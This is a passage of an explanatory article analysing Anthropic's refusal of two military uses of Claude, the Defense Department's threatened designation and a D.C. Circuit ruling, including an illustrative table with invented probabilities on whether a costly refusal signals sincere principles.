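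The threat could lead a cautious developer to conclude that it is safer never to sell to the military than to sell with two conditions, since Google left the drone-swarm contest in February without any reported penalty. The Department would then lose a supplier that was willing to do almost everything it asked.

The D.C. Circuit's ruling also gives developers a reason to choose weaker limits. Because the majority relied on the restrictions trained into Claude, a developer that wants to avoid a designation might put its bans only in the contract. Anthropic's two disputed bans were already only in the contract, and that did not protect it, but a developer with no trained refusals would have a better defence. It would also have almost no way to enforce its limits.

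### Whether a costly refusal is more sincere

Hegseth called Anthropic's refusal "corporate virtue-signaling", meaning that the company was displaying principles it did not really hold. People reasonably suspect this when a company loses nothing by acting on its principles. Hegseth made his accusation harder to believe by punishing Anthropic, because the company then had something to lose by refusing.

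Suppose half of all developers sincerely hold a limit and the other half only want to look principled. The table uses invented chances of refusing, first when a developer would lose only the contract and then when it also fears a designation.

| | Only the contract at stake | Designation threatened |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a sincere developer refuses | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Chance that an insincere one refuses | 0.6 | 0.1 |
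| Share of all developers that refuse | 75% | 30% |
| Share of refusers that are sincere | 60% | 83% |
| Share of signatories that are sincere | 20% | 36% |

The threat makes a refusal better evidence of sincerity, because most of the companies that were pretending now sign. It also makes signing weaker evidence of insincerity, because half of the sincere developers now sign too. OpenAI and Google may therefore believe in their stated limits more than their contracts suggest. The threat also makes a joint refusal much less likely. If five developers decide independently, the chance that all of them refuse falls from about 24 per cent to 0.2 per cent.

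The harm a developer suffers by refusing has to be weighed against any benefit. Michael complained that Anthropic was using the negotiations for its own public relations, and a company can gain staff and customers from a public stand. In an internal message that leaked in March, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater", so he was evidently thinking about commercial rivalry too. But Anthropic could not have known in February that the courts would block the worst of the penalties, and a designation followed by a ban on all business with military contractors is a lot to accept in exchange for good publicity.

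A sincere company can also be wrong. Musk may have been sincere when he refused to turn on Starlink near Crimea, but the Ukrainians still had good reason to object.
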